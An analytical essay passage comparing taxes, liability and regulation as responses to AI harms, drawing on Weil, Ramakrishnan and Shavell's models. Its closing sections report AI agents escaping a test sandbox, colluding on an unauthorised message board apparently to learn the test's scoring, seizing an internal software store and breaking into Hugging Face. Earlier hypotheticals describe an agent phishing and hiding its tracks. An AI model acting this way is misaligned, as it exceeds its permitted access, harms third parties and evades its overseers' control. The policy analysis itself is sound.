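The refund weakens the tax as a deterrent. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax reaches $600 million when data centres use about 55 billion kilowatt-hours in a year. Beyond that point, their combined bill stops growing, apart from administrative costs. If they used twice as much electricity, the average charge would fall to 0.55 cents. The tax rate is also the same for solar power that an operator generates for itself as for power from burning gas. The National Law Review's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data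 Center Electricity Consumption* (2026) concludes that the state wanted to balance its budget, not deter data centres. Virginia also kept a sales tax exemption for data centre equipment, which costs it about $1.9 billion a year according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026). That is more than three times what the state keeps from the new tax.

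Revenue can lead a government to support the activity it taxes. Money from the Virginia tax helps lower health insurance rates for 200,000 people, and Yancey (2026) warns in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates* that this could give the state a stake in seeing more data centres built. The $600 million cap limits that stake for now, but lawmakers could raise the cap.

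A rule in Ohio comes closer to what Pigou had in mind, although it is an electricity tariff rather than a tax. Power companies build for the demand that data centre operators forecast, and when demand falls short, other customers may have to cover the cost. Large data centres in Ohio must therefore pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The rule works because a contract states the capacity and a meter records the use, but nothing comparable exists for the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon.

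### Why an imperfect tax might still be worth having

Refusing to price a risk because the estimates vary amounts to pricing it at zero. In 2007 the US government defended a fuel economy rule that put no value on carbon emissions, arguing that the estimates were too uncertain. The court sent the rule back because, as Prest quotes it, the value was "certainly not zero". Agencies later used the social cost of carbon to assess more than 150 federal rules, despite doubts about it. Zero is almost certainly the wrong price for the risk an AI developer imposes on outsiders, too.

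The rate doesn't have to be exact, either. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe in the $20 billion example is 1%, so the best outcome is a release with safeguards. The developer will buy the safeguards if the government's estimate is above 0.4%, and will release the model if it is below 3.6%, so any estimate in that ninefold range leads to the right decision. This is the strongest point in favour of a crude tax, but it assumes that the government can tell that the safeguards halve the risk and will halve the tax. A flat charge on every release would not reward safeguards, just as the flat tax did not reward careful blasting. Shavell proves this in general form in a model discussed later.

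The government can collect a tax without a victim, proof of who caused what, or a lawsuit. Avi-Yonah objects to relying on the courts because each person a chatbot defames would have to sue separately, and because the copyright case over Google's scanning of library books took ten years. A tax can also cover harms too small or too widely spread for anyone to sue over. The government collects it before a disaster, while the developer still has the money.

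The revenue could pay for oversight. Faivre and Cen report that Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models. Virginia's tax could raise 60 times as much in a year. Fees on tobacco companies already help pay for federal tobacco regulation, and a similar charge on AI developers could fund the research and testing that would make later estimates of the risk less speculative. This charge would only have to cover the cost of oversight, so nobody needs to know the probability of catastrophe to set it. But unless a legislature reserves the money for oversight, it may go to something else, as it did in Virginia.

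Tax offices also know how to collect and audit, and Congress can pass a tax by simple majority under its budget rules, whereas a minority in the Senate can block most other laws. But AI companies have the money and expertise to lobby for exemptions, and they can move their computing to places with lower taxes. Avi-Yonah would address such moves by taxing AI where its users are, since users are harder to move than servers. That protects the revenue, but a country whose people rarely use a model would collect little tax on it and may still suffer from an attack that the model makes possible.

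Weil concedes that any policy to reduce AI risk needs an estimate of that risk, at least implicitly. This includes his own proposal for damages that reflect catastrophes that have not happened. But he argues that a court makes its estimate after a particular system has failed in a particular way, and that the failure is evidence of how dangerous the system was. A tax office has to make its estimate before that evidence exists.

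## How liability charges for harm after it happens

An AI developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, just as a strictly liable blasting firm does. Weil argues that this expectation, rather than the awards themselves, must shape companies' decisions.

### What a developer does when it expects to pay

Suppose a company has built an AI agent that manages databases. In private tests, its engineers have seen the agent delete records it should have left alone, and they estimate a 4% chance that it will do serious damage to outsiders after release. The damage would come to $500 million, which the company could pay. If the company is strictly liable, its expected payment is $20 million.

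The company can reduce that bill in two ways. A monitoring system costs $8 million and would halve the risk, which saves $10 million. A two-month delay costs $6 million and would give the engineers time to cut the risk to 1%, which saves $15 million. The company therefore delays. It doesn't add the monitoring system because that would then save only another $2.5 million.

A rival has a similar agent, but its tests went well and its engineers put the risk at 0.5%. It expects to pay $2.5 million, so neither measure is worth the cost and it releases the agent at once. Both companies have done what is best for society, and no official had to know anything about either agent.

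A tax office that could not tell the agents apart would have to tax each one $11.25 million, based on their average risk of 2.25%. If it cut the tax by three-quarters for any company that delayed, both companies would delay, and the rival would give up $6 million to prevent less than $2 million of expected harm.

After an accident, a court has to find out what the lost records cost their owners. It does not have to decide whether the risk was 4% or 0.5%, because a company with a riskier agent will pay more often. This assumes that the engineers judge the risk correctly and that the company has enough money to pay. Later sections drop both assumptions.

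### Why Weil prefers strict liability to negligence

Weil would apply strict liability to frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing these models to blasting rock or keeping a pet tiger.

One of Weil's reasons is the gap in negligence law that lets a careful developer release a dangerous system. He finds the same gap in road accidents. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding. It does not ask whether the trip was worth the danger to other people, or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car.

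In one example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals strangers' identities with phishing emails and covers its tracks, so the user has no way of knowing. Under negligence, the victims must identify a precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have prevented the theft, and there may not be one. Under strict liability, the victims don't have to identify a precaution, and judges and juries don't have to define reasonable care in a technical field that still has few accepted practices.

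Strict liability would also give developers a reason to look for precautions that nobody yet requires. Suppose a developer that already follows accepted practice expects its system to cause $30 million of harm. A $5 million research project has an even chance of finding a way to halve that harm. Under strict liability, the project saves the developer $7.5 million on average, so the developer pays for it. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing for the remaining harm, so the project saves it nothing. Weil thinks developers know best where to look, whether in a model's basic design, in research on its inner workings, or in a long trial inside the company before release.

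The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan replied in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is less limited than this, because releasing a dangerous model can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In the lawsuits Ramakrishnan found over models' dangerous behaviour, every AI developer said it had taken reasonable precautions, and none said the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. He concedes that judges sometimes dismiss claims that an activity was too dangerous to carry out at all.

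These precedents weaken Weil's claim that negligence law can't cover the decision to release a model, though a drug that nobody should take is an easier case than a model that is useful to millions and occasionally dangerous. Ramakrishnan would also let victims take a negligence case to a jury just by showing that a model had clearly malfunctioned, such as by encouraging a user's suicide. That would help the phishing victims. But the developer could still avoid paying by convincing the jury it had been careful, so it would have less reason to look for new precautions.

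An advantage of negligence over strict liability is that, to prove carelessness, victims must find out how the company made its decisions. Under strict liability, they can win without doing so. Ramakrishnan cites research showing that such investigations by private lawyers helped to start American car recalls. Lawsuits against OpenAI already allege that it squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week.

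### Regulation first, with lawsuits to fill the gaps

Weil's 2024 essay replied to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024). They want tort law to fill the gap until governments regulate frontier AI, and to support regulators afterwards. If they had to choose between tort law and regulation, they would probably choose regulation.

Some of their reasons, covered in later sections, concern harms that victims can't trace or developers can't pay for. Another is that lawsuits can take years or even decades. Because the parties settle most claims, judges also get few chances to say what the law requires. Judges and juries may also lack the technical knowledge to assess a developer's precautions, and many of the experts who could explain them have close ties to AI companies.

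Even so, van der Merwe and colleagues see strengths in tort law. It covers new activities by default, and companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. In one of their hypothetical cases, a model's computer worm escapes from a company's test environment and damages other people's machines. The Hugging Face break-in two years later was similar enough to show that the gap they wanted to fill existed.

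Weil answers the complaint about slowness by asking legislatures to set the liability rules in advance. That would work, but The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* highlights that liability can adapt to new technology without new legislation, and Weil's approach gives up part of that advantage. If both sides need a legislature to act, they disagree only about what it should do.

Weil thinks regulators are good at enforcing known precautions and poor at getting companies to look for new ones. He argues that a developer that expects to pay for accidents would adopt the worthwhile known precautions anyway, so regulation would hold back innovation at least as much as liability would for the same reduction in risk. He offers no measurements to support this prediction. The evidence that courts are slow is much stronger, but it does not show that an AI regulator would do better.

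Liability may also discourage developers from learning about the risks their systems pose. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a developer might avoid investigating a danger because the records could later help a victim prove negligence. Strict liability removes that worry, but Ramakrishnan points out that it makes evidence linking a model to an injury more costly to the developer, because that link is enough to make the developer pay.

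His example is a developer deciding whether to publish a model for anyone to download or to run it on its own servers, where it can keep logs. If someone uses the published model in a cyberattack, the victims will struggle to prove which model was used. Strict liability therefore gives the developer a reason to choose the riskier kind of release. Negligence does too, but the developer then also risks a court finding that choice careless. Lawsuits over toxic chemicals have created similar reasons not to test, so the problem has some precedent, though nobody has measured how large the effect is in AI.

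Ramakrishnan's view has changed as AI has advanced. In September 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature and that governments should build on tort law. By 2026 he thought highly dangerous capabilities were emerging and governments urgently needed the power to check developers' safety work before any harm occurred.

### Liability instead of Europe's risk tiers

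Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) make a European version of the argument for liability in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*. They criticise a late draft of the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into tiers. The Act bans some practices, imposes detailed duties on high-risk uses such as hiring, and places much lighter requirements on the rest.

The draft required the data behind high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Kretschmer and colleagues object that nobody can check a dataset for errors without knowing the truth, and that the truth changes as the world does. The draft also relied on human overseers, who react too slowly to stop some failures and will rarely see the uncommon ones. The final law softened the data requirement but kept the tiers.

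One proposal would make developers and the businesses that deploy AI liable for different failures. The developer would be liable if a country redesigns its number plates and a car park's software stops recognising them, but the car park's operator would be liable if a driver gets in with a fake plate. The developer and the operator would share liability for attempts to manipulate a system that keeps learning from its users, as a chatbot may. Both would also have to correct unlawful results quickly, and the developer could not use a contract to pass this duty on to its customers.

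The objections to the draft, which rest on well-known properties of data and machine learning, are stronger than the case for the replacement, which rests on examples. A duty to correct results works better for a libellous search answer than for an attack that has already happened. Kretschmer and colleagues would still let society ban some systems outright. They also warn that too much liability for developers could favour large firms, which can bear the legal risk more easily, and push development towards uses where the developer is unlikely to have to pay.

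### Benefits that a developer cannot charge for

The most serious objection to strict liability is that AI also benefits outsiders. A developer that pays for all the harm it causes but earns only part of the benefit will hold back products that would leave society better off. Van der Merwe and colleagues raise this as a danger of liability in general, and Ramakrishnan uses it to argue in detail for negligence.

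Suppose a model can answer a certain kind of question about software flaws. The answers would save businesses $50 million by helping them repair their systems, but the developer can charge only $5 million for them. The answers would also help criminals do $20 million of damage to other people. Society would gain $30 million overall if the model answered, but a strictly liable developer would lose $15 million, so it would train the model to refuse.

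Weil would use subsidies to reward such benefits, and Shavell has made the same argument about strict liability in general. Weil notes that not holding developers liable for the harm they cause is also a subsidy, but a poorly targeted one. Ramakrishnan replies that a subsidy works only if it is tied to the particular behaviour. The table applies his point to the example, with amounts in millions of dollars.

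| Rule | Developer's gain if the model answers | Developer's gain if it refuses | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | −15 | 0 | Refuse |
| Strict liability, with a subsidy of 45 for the model as a whole | 30 | 45 | Refuse |
| Strict liability, with a subsidy of 45 for these answers | 30 | 0 | Answer |
| Negligence, if a court would find answering reasonable | 5 | 0 | Answer |

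An official must know in advance how much a particular kind of answer is worth to outsiders to set the right subsidy. Weil rejects a tax on AI risk because officials can't measure the harm beforehand, and the benefits look no easier to measure. A negligence rule avoids the calculation only if the court can tell that answering was reasonable. It also leaves the victims to bear the $20 million.

The same problem could arise wherever a model gives useful but risky help. Ramakrishnan's examples include advice about safe doses of a common medicine and a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. Strict liability could also encourage developers to sell chatbots to business customers rather than the public, because business customers are less likely to be in a mental health crisis.

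One answer is to limit strict liability to harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, and leave most everyday cases, such as medical advice, to negligence. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line, because attacking a power grid and finding flaws in complicated code differ mainly in how much risk they create. He adds that once such capabilities are common, releasing a model with them may help defenders more than attackers. If so, strict liability would be most likely to discourage a release when it had become useful.

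### What liability has done to innovation elsewhere

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, use a simple model to show why liability need not reduce innovation overall. A firm has an existing technology, marked 0, and can try to develop a new one, marked 1. Its best level of effort, which in the model is also its chance of success, is

*x* = (*b*₁ − *b*₀) + (*r*₀ − *r*₁) × *H*

Here *b* is the profit from each technology before liability, on a scale from 0 to 1, *r* is the chance that it injures someone, and *H* is what the firm expects an injury to cost it. Liability shifts innovation towards safer products. Suppose the new technology adds 0.3 to profit but raises the chance of injury from 10% to 20%. Doubling *H* from 1 to 2 then lowers the effort from 0.2 to 0.1. If the new technology instead lowers the chance of injury to 5%, the same doubling raises the effort from 0.35 to 0.4.

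The few large studies that Galasso and Luo review fit this pattern. Among large American manufacturers in the early 1980s, firms with higher liability insurance costs spent relatively more on research, except where those costs were very high. This is only a correlation. Better evidence comes from American states that capped some of the damages patients could win from doctors. After the caps, patents on medical devices fell by 15% on average. The fall was largest in the fields where patients sued most often, probably because the caps left doctors there with less need for devices that made treatment safer. The number of the most valuable patents did not fall.

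Liability can also do damage, as it did with jaw implants. The manufacturer Vitek went bankrupt in 1990 under a flood of lawsuits, and patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material. DuPont won every case, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million, while its revenue from the implants had been a few thousand dollars. Many suppliers left the market. Over the next five years, patents on implants fell substantially compared with patents on other medical devices, and in 1998 Congress exempted most suppliers of implant materials from liability.

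None of these studies concerns frontier AI, but together they help clarify the dispute. Weil argues that if AI is as promising as its supporters think, companies will keep investing in it even if they have to pay for the harm. In the model, too, liability rarely stops a firm from developing something far more profitable than what it already sells. Liability matters more where the extra profit is small, as in many of Ramakrishnan's examples. A developer is in much the same position as DuPont if it earns very little from a hospital's use of its AI model but could owe millions if the hospital adapts it badly.

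The policy writer Dean Ball makes a broader version of the objection in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. He notes that Covid vaccines, SpaceX launches, mobile phone towers and social media all had some protection from liability, and he fears that lawsuits could end the long run of growth in American software. But the success of these protected products doesn't prove that they would have failed without protection. Childhood vaccines are a better example, because vaccine development recovered after Congress shielded manufacturers from liability in 1986, according to legal research that Ramakrishnan cites.

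Ball also objects to the "casino dynamics" of tort law, in which a lucky few win large sums. Uneven awards need not weaken a developer's incentives if they match the harm on average, but they make the expected cost harder to estimate. He would consider protecting companies that follow industry standards or accept a central regulator. More adventurously, he suggests having AI systems negotiate a contract between the developer and each business customer. The contract would settle who pays for which harm, in return for protection from lawsuits. He does not expect these contracts to cover catastrophes.

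A reader of the essay pointed out that an injured stranger has no contract with the developer. Ball suggests the contracts could provide compensation for third parties, but the two sides of a contract would have little reason to make it generous, since neither would receive it. Legislators could set a minimum, as Ball proposes for contracts in general, but they would have to decide before any accident how much protection strangers need.

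## Taxes and liability compared in one model

Weil prefers liability because officials struggle to measure AI's risks beforehand, while victims can often trace the harm afterwards. Both claims are matters of degree, and a tax based on a poor estimate may still work better than a lawsuit that victims rarely bring. Shavell's *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2010), published in the *American Economic Review* in 2011, sets out a short model of this trade-off to explain why the law relies on liability for most accidents and on taxes for very few. The paper does not discuss AI, but it makes the same comparison as Weil and shows what the choice between taxes and liability depends on.

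### One tax for safe and dangerous firms

Suppose companies ship oil past a coast. A company that makes *x* voyages gains *b*(*x*), and each extra voyage adds less than the one before. Each voyage does expected harm *y* to people on shore. Some companies' ships have weaker hulls or sail closer to fishing grounds, so *y* differs between companies. A company knows its own *y*, but the state can't observe it. Society's net gain from the company is *b*(*x*) − *xy*, which is greatest when one more voyage is worth exactly *y* to the company.

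In an example with amounts in millions of dollars, *b*(*x*) = 10*x* − *x*²/2, so one more voyage is worth 10 − *x*. Half the companies are safe, with *y* = 2, and half are dangerous, with *y* = 6. Ideally, a safe company makes eight voyages and a dangerous one makes four. Society then gains 32 from each safe company and 8 from each dangerous one, an average of 20 per company. If nobody charges the companies for the harm, they all make ten voyages and the average gain falls to 10.

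If the state taxes voyages, it has to charge every company the same rate, so they all make the same number of voyages, *x*. The average gain to society is then *b*(*x*) − *x* × *E*(*y*), where *E*(*y*) is the average harm per voyage. A single company that did the average harm would produce the same gain, so the best tax is *E*(*y*), or 4 in the example. At that rate every company makes six voyages, which is two too few for the safe companies and two too many for the dangerous ones, and the average gain to society is 18.

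Under strict liability, a company pays for the actual harm, *y* per voyage, if someone sues, which happens with probability *p*. It therefore expects to pay *py* per voyage and makes 10 − *py* voyages. Dangerous companies make fewer voyages than safe ones, even though no official has estimated how dangerous each company is. But if *p* is below 1, all of them make too many voyages because they don't pay for all the harm they cause. If victims sue half the time, safe companies make nine voyages and dangerous ones seven, and the average gain is 17.5, slightly less than under the tax.

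### How often victims must sue

In this example, a company that makes *d* voyages more or fewer than the ideal number causes a social loss of *d*²/2. Under the tax, *d* is 2 for every company, so the average loss is 2. Under liability, *d* is (1 − *p*)*y*, so the average loss is 10(1 − *p*)². Liability is better when 10(1 − *p*)² is less than 2, which means *p* is above about 0.55.

Shavell proves that there is always a threshold in the likelihood of a suit above which liability works better than the tax. If nobody ever sues, liability does nothing and the tax is better. Liability steadily improves as suits become more likely, and when every victim sues it gives the ideal result, which the tax can't give as long as the companies differ.

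The threshold for *p* depends on how much the harm per voyage differs between companies. If it were 3.5 for half the companies and 4.5 for the rest, a tax of 4 would be nearly right for everyone, and liability would be better only if *p* were above 0.88. With harms of 1 and 7, the threshold falls to 0.4.

The chance of suit above which liability beats the tax falls much further if a few companies create all the danger. Suppose one company in ten does harm of 8 per voyage and the others do none. Liability is then better than the tax if victims sue just over 5% of the time. This threshold is so low because the best tax removes only a tenth of the loss that would occur without any policy. Liability removes about as little when the chance of suit is 5%.

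Courts could instead raise damages to make up for harms that never lead to a lawsuit. Shavell leaves this out of the model because a company may be unable to pay the larger award, and its expected payment would then still be too low.

### Full liability with a smaller tax

A state that uses both a tax and liability should impose full liability and use the tax only to cover harm that doesn't lead to a suit. In the example, the best tax is (1 − *p*) × *E*(*y*), or 2 if victims sue half the time. A safe company expects to pay 3 per voyage and a dangerous one 5. The table compares the results.

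| Policy, if victims sue half the time | Voyages by a safe company | Voyages by a dangerous company | Average gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tax of 4 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Liability | 9 | 7 | 17.5 |
| Liability and a tax of 2 | 7 | 5 | 19.5 |
| Ideal | 8 | 4 | 20 |

Shavell shows that reducing the damages because the company has already paid a tax would be a mistake. If courts awarded only half the harm and the state raised the tax to 3 to compensate, the average charge would still be 4, but safe companies would expect to pay 3.5 and dangerous ones 4.5. These charges are further from the harm each type does, and the average gain falls to 18.9.

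The best tax is positive whenever some harm escapes suit. Shavell proves that this tax is also less than the average harm if the companies' gains meet a technical condition about how quickly extra activity loses its value. The gains in this example do not meet it, but the best tax is still below the average harm of 4.

### Precautions that do not lower the tax

In a second version of the model, all the companies are alike, but each can make its voyages safer, for example by training the crew, installing sonar or hiring a pilot boat in port. Shavell assumes that the tax does not depend on these precautions, either because officials would find them costly to check or because the company takes them after the state has set the tax. The company therefore has no reason to take any. The best tax equals the harm done by a careless voyage. It leads companies to make the right number of voyages given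 how dangerous their ships are, but the ships remain far too dangerous.

Under liability, a company that spends *e* on precautions per voyage and does expected harm *y*(*e*) chooses *e* to minimise *e* + *p* × *y*(*e*). The best choice for society minimises *e* + *y*(*e*). So the company takes some precautions, but too few.

Suppose a careless voyage does harm of 8, spending 1 on precautions cuts the harm to 4, and spending 3 cuts it to 1. Voyages are worth the same to the company as before. Spending 3 is best for society, because precautions and harm then total 4, compared with 5 if the company spends 1 and 8 if it spends nothing.

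| Policy, if victims sue half the time | Spending on precautions per voyage | Voyages | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Liability | 1 | 7 | 10.5 |
| Liability and a tax of 2 | 1 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Ideal | 3 | 6 | 18 |

Here liability is better than the tax when victims sue more than a quarter of the time, because the cheaper precaution then saves the company money. Again, the best combination is full liability and a tax on only the harm for which victims don't sue. The tax reduces the number of voyages, but it cannot make the company take the precautions it skips.

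The flat tax that gave the blasting firm no reason to be careful is one example of this. The model may understate how well real taxes can work, since an official could check that a ship has sonar and reduce its tax. An AI developer could likewise receive a discount for a safeguard that outsiders can verify. The model applies best to precautions that outsiders can't verify, such as how thoroughly a company investigates a worrying test result.

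### Whether AI is more like pollution or an oil spill

Shavell conjectures that taxes may suit pollution of the air or large bodies of water, because a given amount of a pollutant tends to do similar harm whoever releases it, and victims struggle to prove where it came from. He thinks liability may be better for most other harm to outsiders, such as oil spills and crane accidents, because the danger varies a great deal and the injurer can do much to reduce it. The conjecture fits how governments use the two policies, but he does not measure the variation in danger or the chance that an injurer is sued for any industry.

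Some of AI's side effects are ordinary pollution. A data centre's carbon emissions do the same damage whether its computers are training a weather model or a hacking tool, so a tax on emissions is suitable.

The harm caused by AI systems' behaviour is more like an oil spill. Two developers can use the same amount of computing and create very different risks, and many of the precautions are taken inside the company. In the model, both features favour liability over a tax on computing or tokens, but only if the chance of a successful suit is high enough. That chance varies widely among AI harms.

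Both policies work poorly against a harm that is hard to measure beforehand and hard to trace afterwards. If a few unidentifiable developers create most of the danger and victims rarely win in court, the threshold may favour liability, but most of the harm will continue. Liability can therefore work better than a tax in the model and still not work well for AI.

### When the most dangerous firms are hardest to sue

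Shavell assumes every company has the same chance of being sued. Suppose instead that safe shipping companies always pay for the harm they do, while victims successfully sue dangerous ones only a quarter of the time. The average of the two probabilities is 0.625, which is above the original threshold of 0.55. But a safe company expects to pay 2 per voyage and a dangerous one only 1.5, so dangerous companies sail more than safe ones. The average gain under liability is 14.9, compared with 18 under the tax.

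Here the state would do better to use the tax alone than to combine it with full liability, because with full liability even the best additional tax raises the average gain to only 17.5. The same problem could arise with AI if the worst attacks are also the hardest to trace. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer can also make a suit less likely by publishing its model.

The model's most important omission is that some injurers cannot pay, which is a smaller problem for a tax than for liability. In Weil's example of a possible $1 trillion catastrophe, a large developer might manage the $2 billion tax, but no company could pay the damages. In a longer and less formal companion paper, *Corrective Taxation versus Liability as a Solution*, Shavell (2011) counts inability to pay among the main weaknesses of liability.

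The model also has a single injurer, whereas AI often reaches the public through a chain of companies. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, an AI provider that becomes liable for accidents at the firms that build on its model passes the cost on to them through higher fees, and neither profits nor investment in safety changes. The paper assumes simple linear costs, but its result suggests that making developers liable will not always make them spend more on safety.

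Liability can also fail when the injurers are victims too. *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell 2019) considers a crash between two self-driving cars in which each owner loses $25,000. If each owner pays for the other's loss, both end up $25,000 worse off, the same as without liability, although the crash cost $50,000 in total. Liability therefore gives neither owner any added reason to buy a safer car or travel less. Making the manufacturers liable does not help, because they pass the cost on to the owners, who still receive compensation for their own losses.

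Under Shavell's solution, each side pays $25,000 to the state and also bears its own loss. As with a tax, the money goes to the state, but nobody has to estimate the risk in advance. Victims would have to rely on their own insurance and would have little reason to report an accident. This is a bigger problem for a data leak that only the victim has noticed than for a car crash.

### Liability and safety regulation

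A government can also tell firms what precautions to take. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) compares this kind of regulation with liability. It assumes that a regulator must set one standard for every firm because it can't see how much harm each might do. The standard is therefore too strict for some firms and too lax for others, much like the tax on voyages. Liability reflects how dangerous each firm is, but it is too weak if victims might not sue or the firm might not be able to pay.

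In his example, an accident would do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm. The ideal spending on precautions runs from about $69 for the least dangerous firm to $92 for the most dangerous. If the regulator acts alone, its best standard is $86.12. The table compares that standard with liability for three combinations of the firms' assets and the chance of a lawsuit.

| Assets of each firm | Chance of suit | Better policy on its own | Best standard alongside liability |
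|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first case, the standard affects only firms that would do less than about $13,000 of harm, because the rest already spend more than $70 to avoid liability. The regulator can therefore set a low minimum and spare the safest firms some needless expense. In the last case, liability would not lead any firm to spend more than about $80, so it adds nothing to the standard.

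Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is better: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether they would be sued, and what each policy costs to administer. He argues that these factors explain why the law leaves most everyday accidents to liability but regulates many dangers to health and the environment.

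Someone cutting down a tree in a back garden knows more than any agency about the danger to the neighbour's garage. Regulation makes more sense where the danger is obvious, as with driving explosives through a tunnel, or where it takes specialists to understand it. Understanding AI's dangers takes specialists too, but liability has the advantage because many of them work for the developers, which also know the most about their own models.

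However, developers may not know enough either. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated assessments cannot reliably anticipate harm that emerges only when people use an AI system, so the law should focus more on what happens afterwards. This is a good argument for compensating victims but a weaker one for liability as a deterrent, because a developer won't take precautions against a danger it has no reason to expect.

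A regulator may also know something the firms don't. Shavell extends his example by adding harm of $0, $10,000 or $20,000, and only the regulator knows the amount. For firms with $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of suit, the best standard alongside liability is $70 if the hidden harm is $10,000 and $81 if it is $20,000. If there is no hidden harm, the firms already take more than enough care and need no standard.

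An agency that tests several AI companies' models might learn of a danger that all the models share. Shavell assumes that the regulator can't tell the firms what it knows, because the information is too complex or technical. AI developers could probably understand a technical warning, but an agency might be unable to share classified intelligence about a terrorist group's plans.

Regulation has an advantage over liability when the company responsible might be unable to pay for all the harm, as in an AI catastrophe or a nuclear accident, which is Shavell's example. This advantage is much smaller when a large company's AI system does ordinary damage. Regulation also has an advantage when the company is unlikely to be sued because victims can't trace the harm, it appears only years later, or it is spread so thinly that nobody finds it worth suing.

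Liability can cost less to administer than a tax, because courts act only after someone suffers harm, whereas a regulator has to check firms that may never have an accident. Liability saves a great deal when accidents are rare and there are many firms, as with the businesses that use AI. It saves less for the most advanced models, because only a few companies make them and inspecting them all would be comparatively cheap.

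Lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that for every dollar a victim receives, the two sides and the courts spend at least another dollar on the process. These costs can also prevent useful suits. Suppose an AI agent wrongly charges each of a million people $20, and its developer could have prevented this for $200,000, or 1% of the harm. If each person had to sue separately, none would, and the developer would have no financial reason to fix the agent.

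The four factors support liability for AI accidents that developers can foresee, victims can trace and companies can pay for. Frontier AI's worst risks do not fit either of Shavell's groups well, because developers know the most about them but could not pay for the harm. Combining a minimum standard with liability is a reasonable response, since the standard still applies where the threat of damages is too weak.

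In Shavell's models, a firm that pays the tax or meets the standard remains fully liable. Schwartzstein and Shleifer reach a different conclusion in a later model, in which courts make mistakes and society gains more from innovation than the innovating firm does. Fear of a mistaken award can then discourage a useful product. They find that it may be worth learning in advance how risky firms are and setting safety standards accordingly, and that a firm that complies should sometimes owe lower damages, and sometimes none. This could help a developer whose AI model benefits many people who never pay for it, but the government would have to learn enough about the AI model's risks before releasing the developer from liability.

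## Which AI harms can be traced to someone who can be sued

To win compensation, the victim of an AI accident must find out whose system did the damage, prove that it did, and sue a defendant that a court can force to pay. The chance of doing all three is the *p* in Shavell's comparison of taxes and liability, and it is much higher for some AI harms than for others. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, even a technology company with excellent records did not know who had attacked it until OpenAI got in touch.

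### How Hugging Face found out who had attacked it

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computers, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents found a way out on 8 July. They suspected that Hugging Face held material that would help them with the test, and they got into its systems using login credentials that some Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, copied four private collections of code and gained administrator access to part of its network. The evaluation group METR later examined the agents' messages and reasoning. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they were not supposed to have,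 and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

Hugging Face suffered most of the harm. It had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. Its customers lost little. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with the test. The agents also misused the account of someone who stored files with another company, and broke into a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal.

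Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through its own monitoring, and announced it on 16 July. By then it had records of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. But its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says Hugging Face did not know which model the attacker had used, or even whether an AI company was hosting the model. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

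OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble on its own systems. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to agents misusing an internal software store during the same kind of test, and they decided not to stop the test. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of the store. They shut it down and resumed testing two days later. After another alert on 19 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved elsewhere. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face had already cancelled two of those credentials because of the break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

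Identifying the source took nine days from the first break-in and four from the public announcement. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's report, its own alert came first, but that alert concerned damage to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI learned that the agents had harmed someone else only through the exchange with Hugging Face. METR could not settle the point because its investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident.

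Some of the early attribution was also wrong. Dubach recounts in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that on 30 July Hugging Face corrected its account of other parties' roles. The organisation that maintains the test had not taken part, and an unknown third party had set up the outside program that the agents used. A victim who sued before the correction might have named the wrong defendant.

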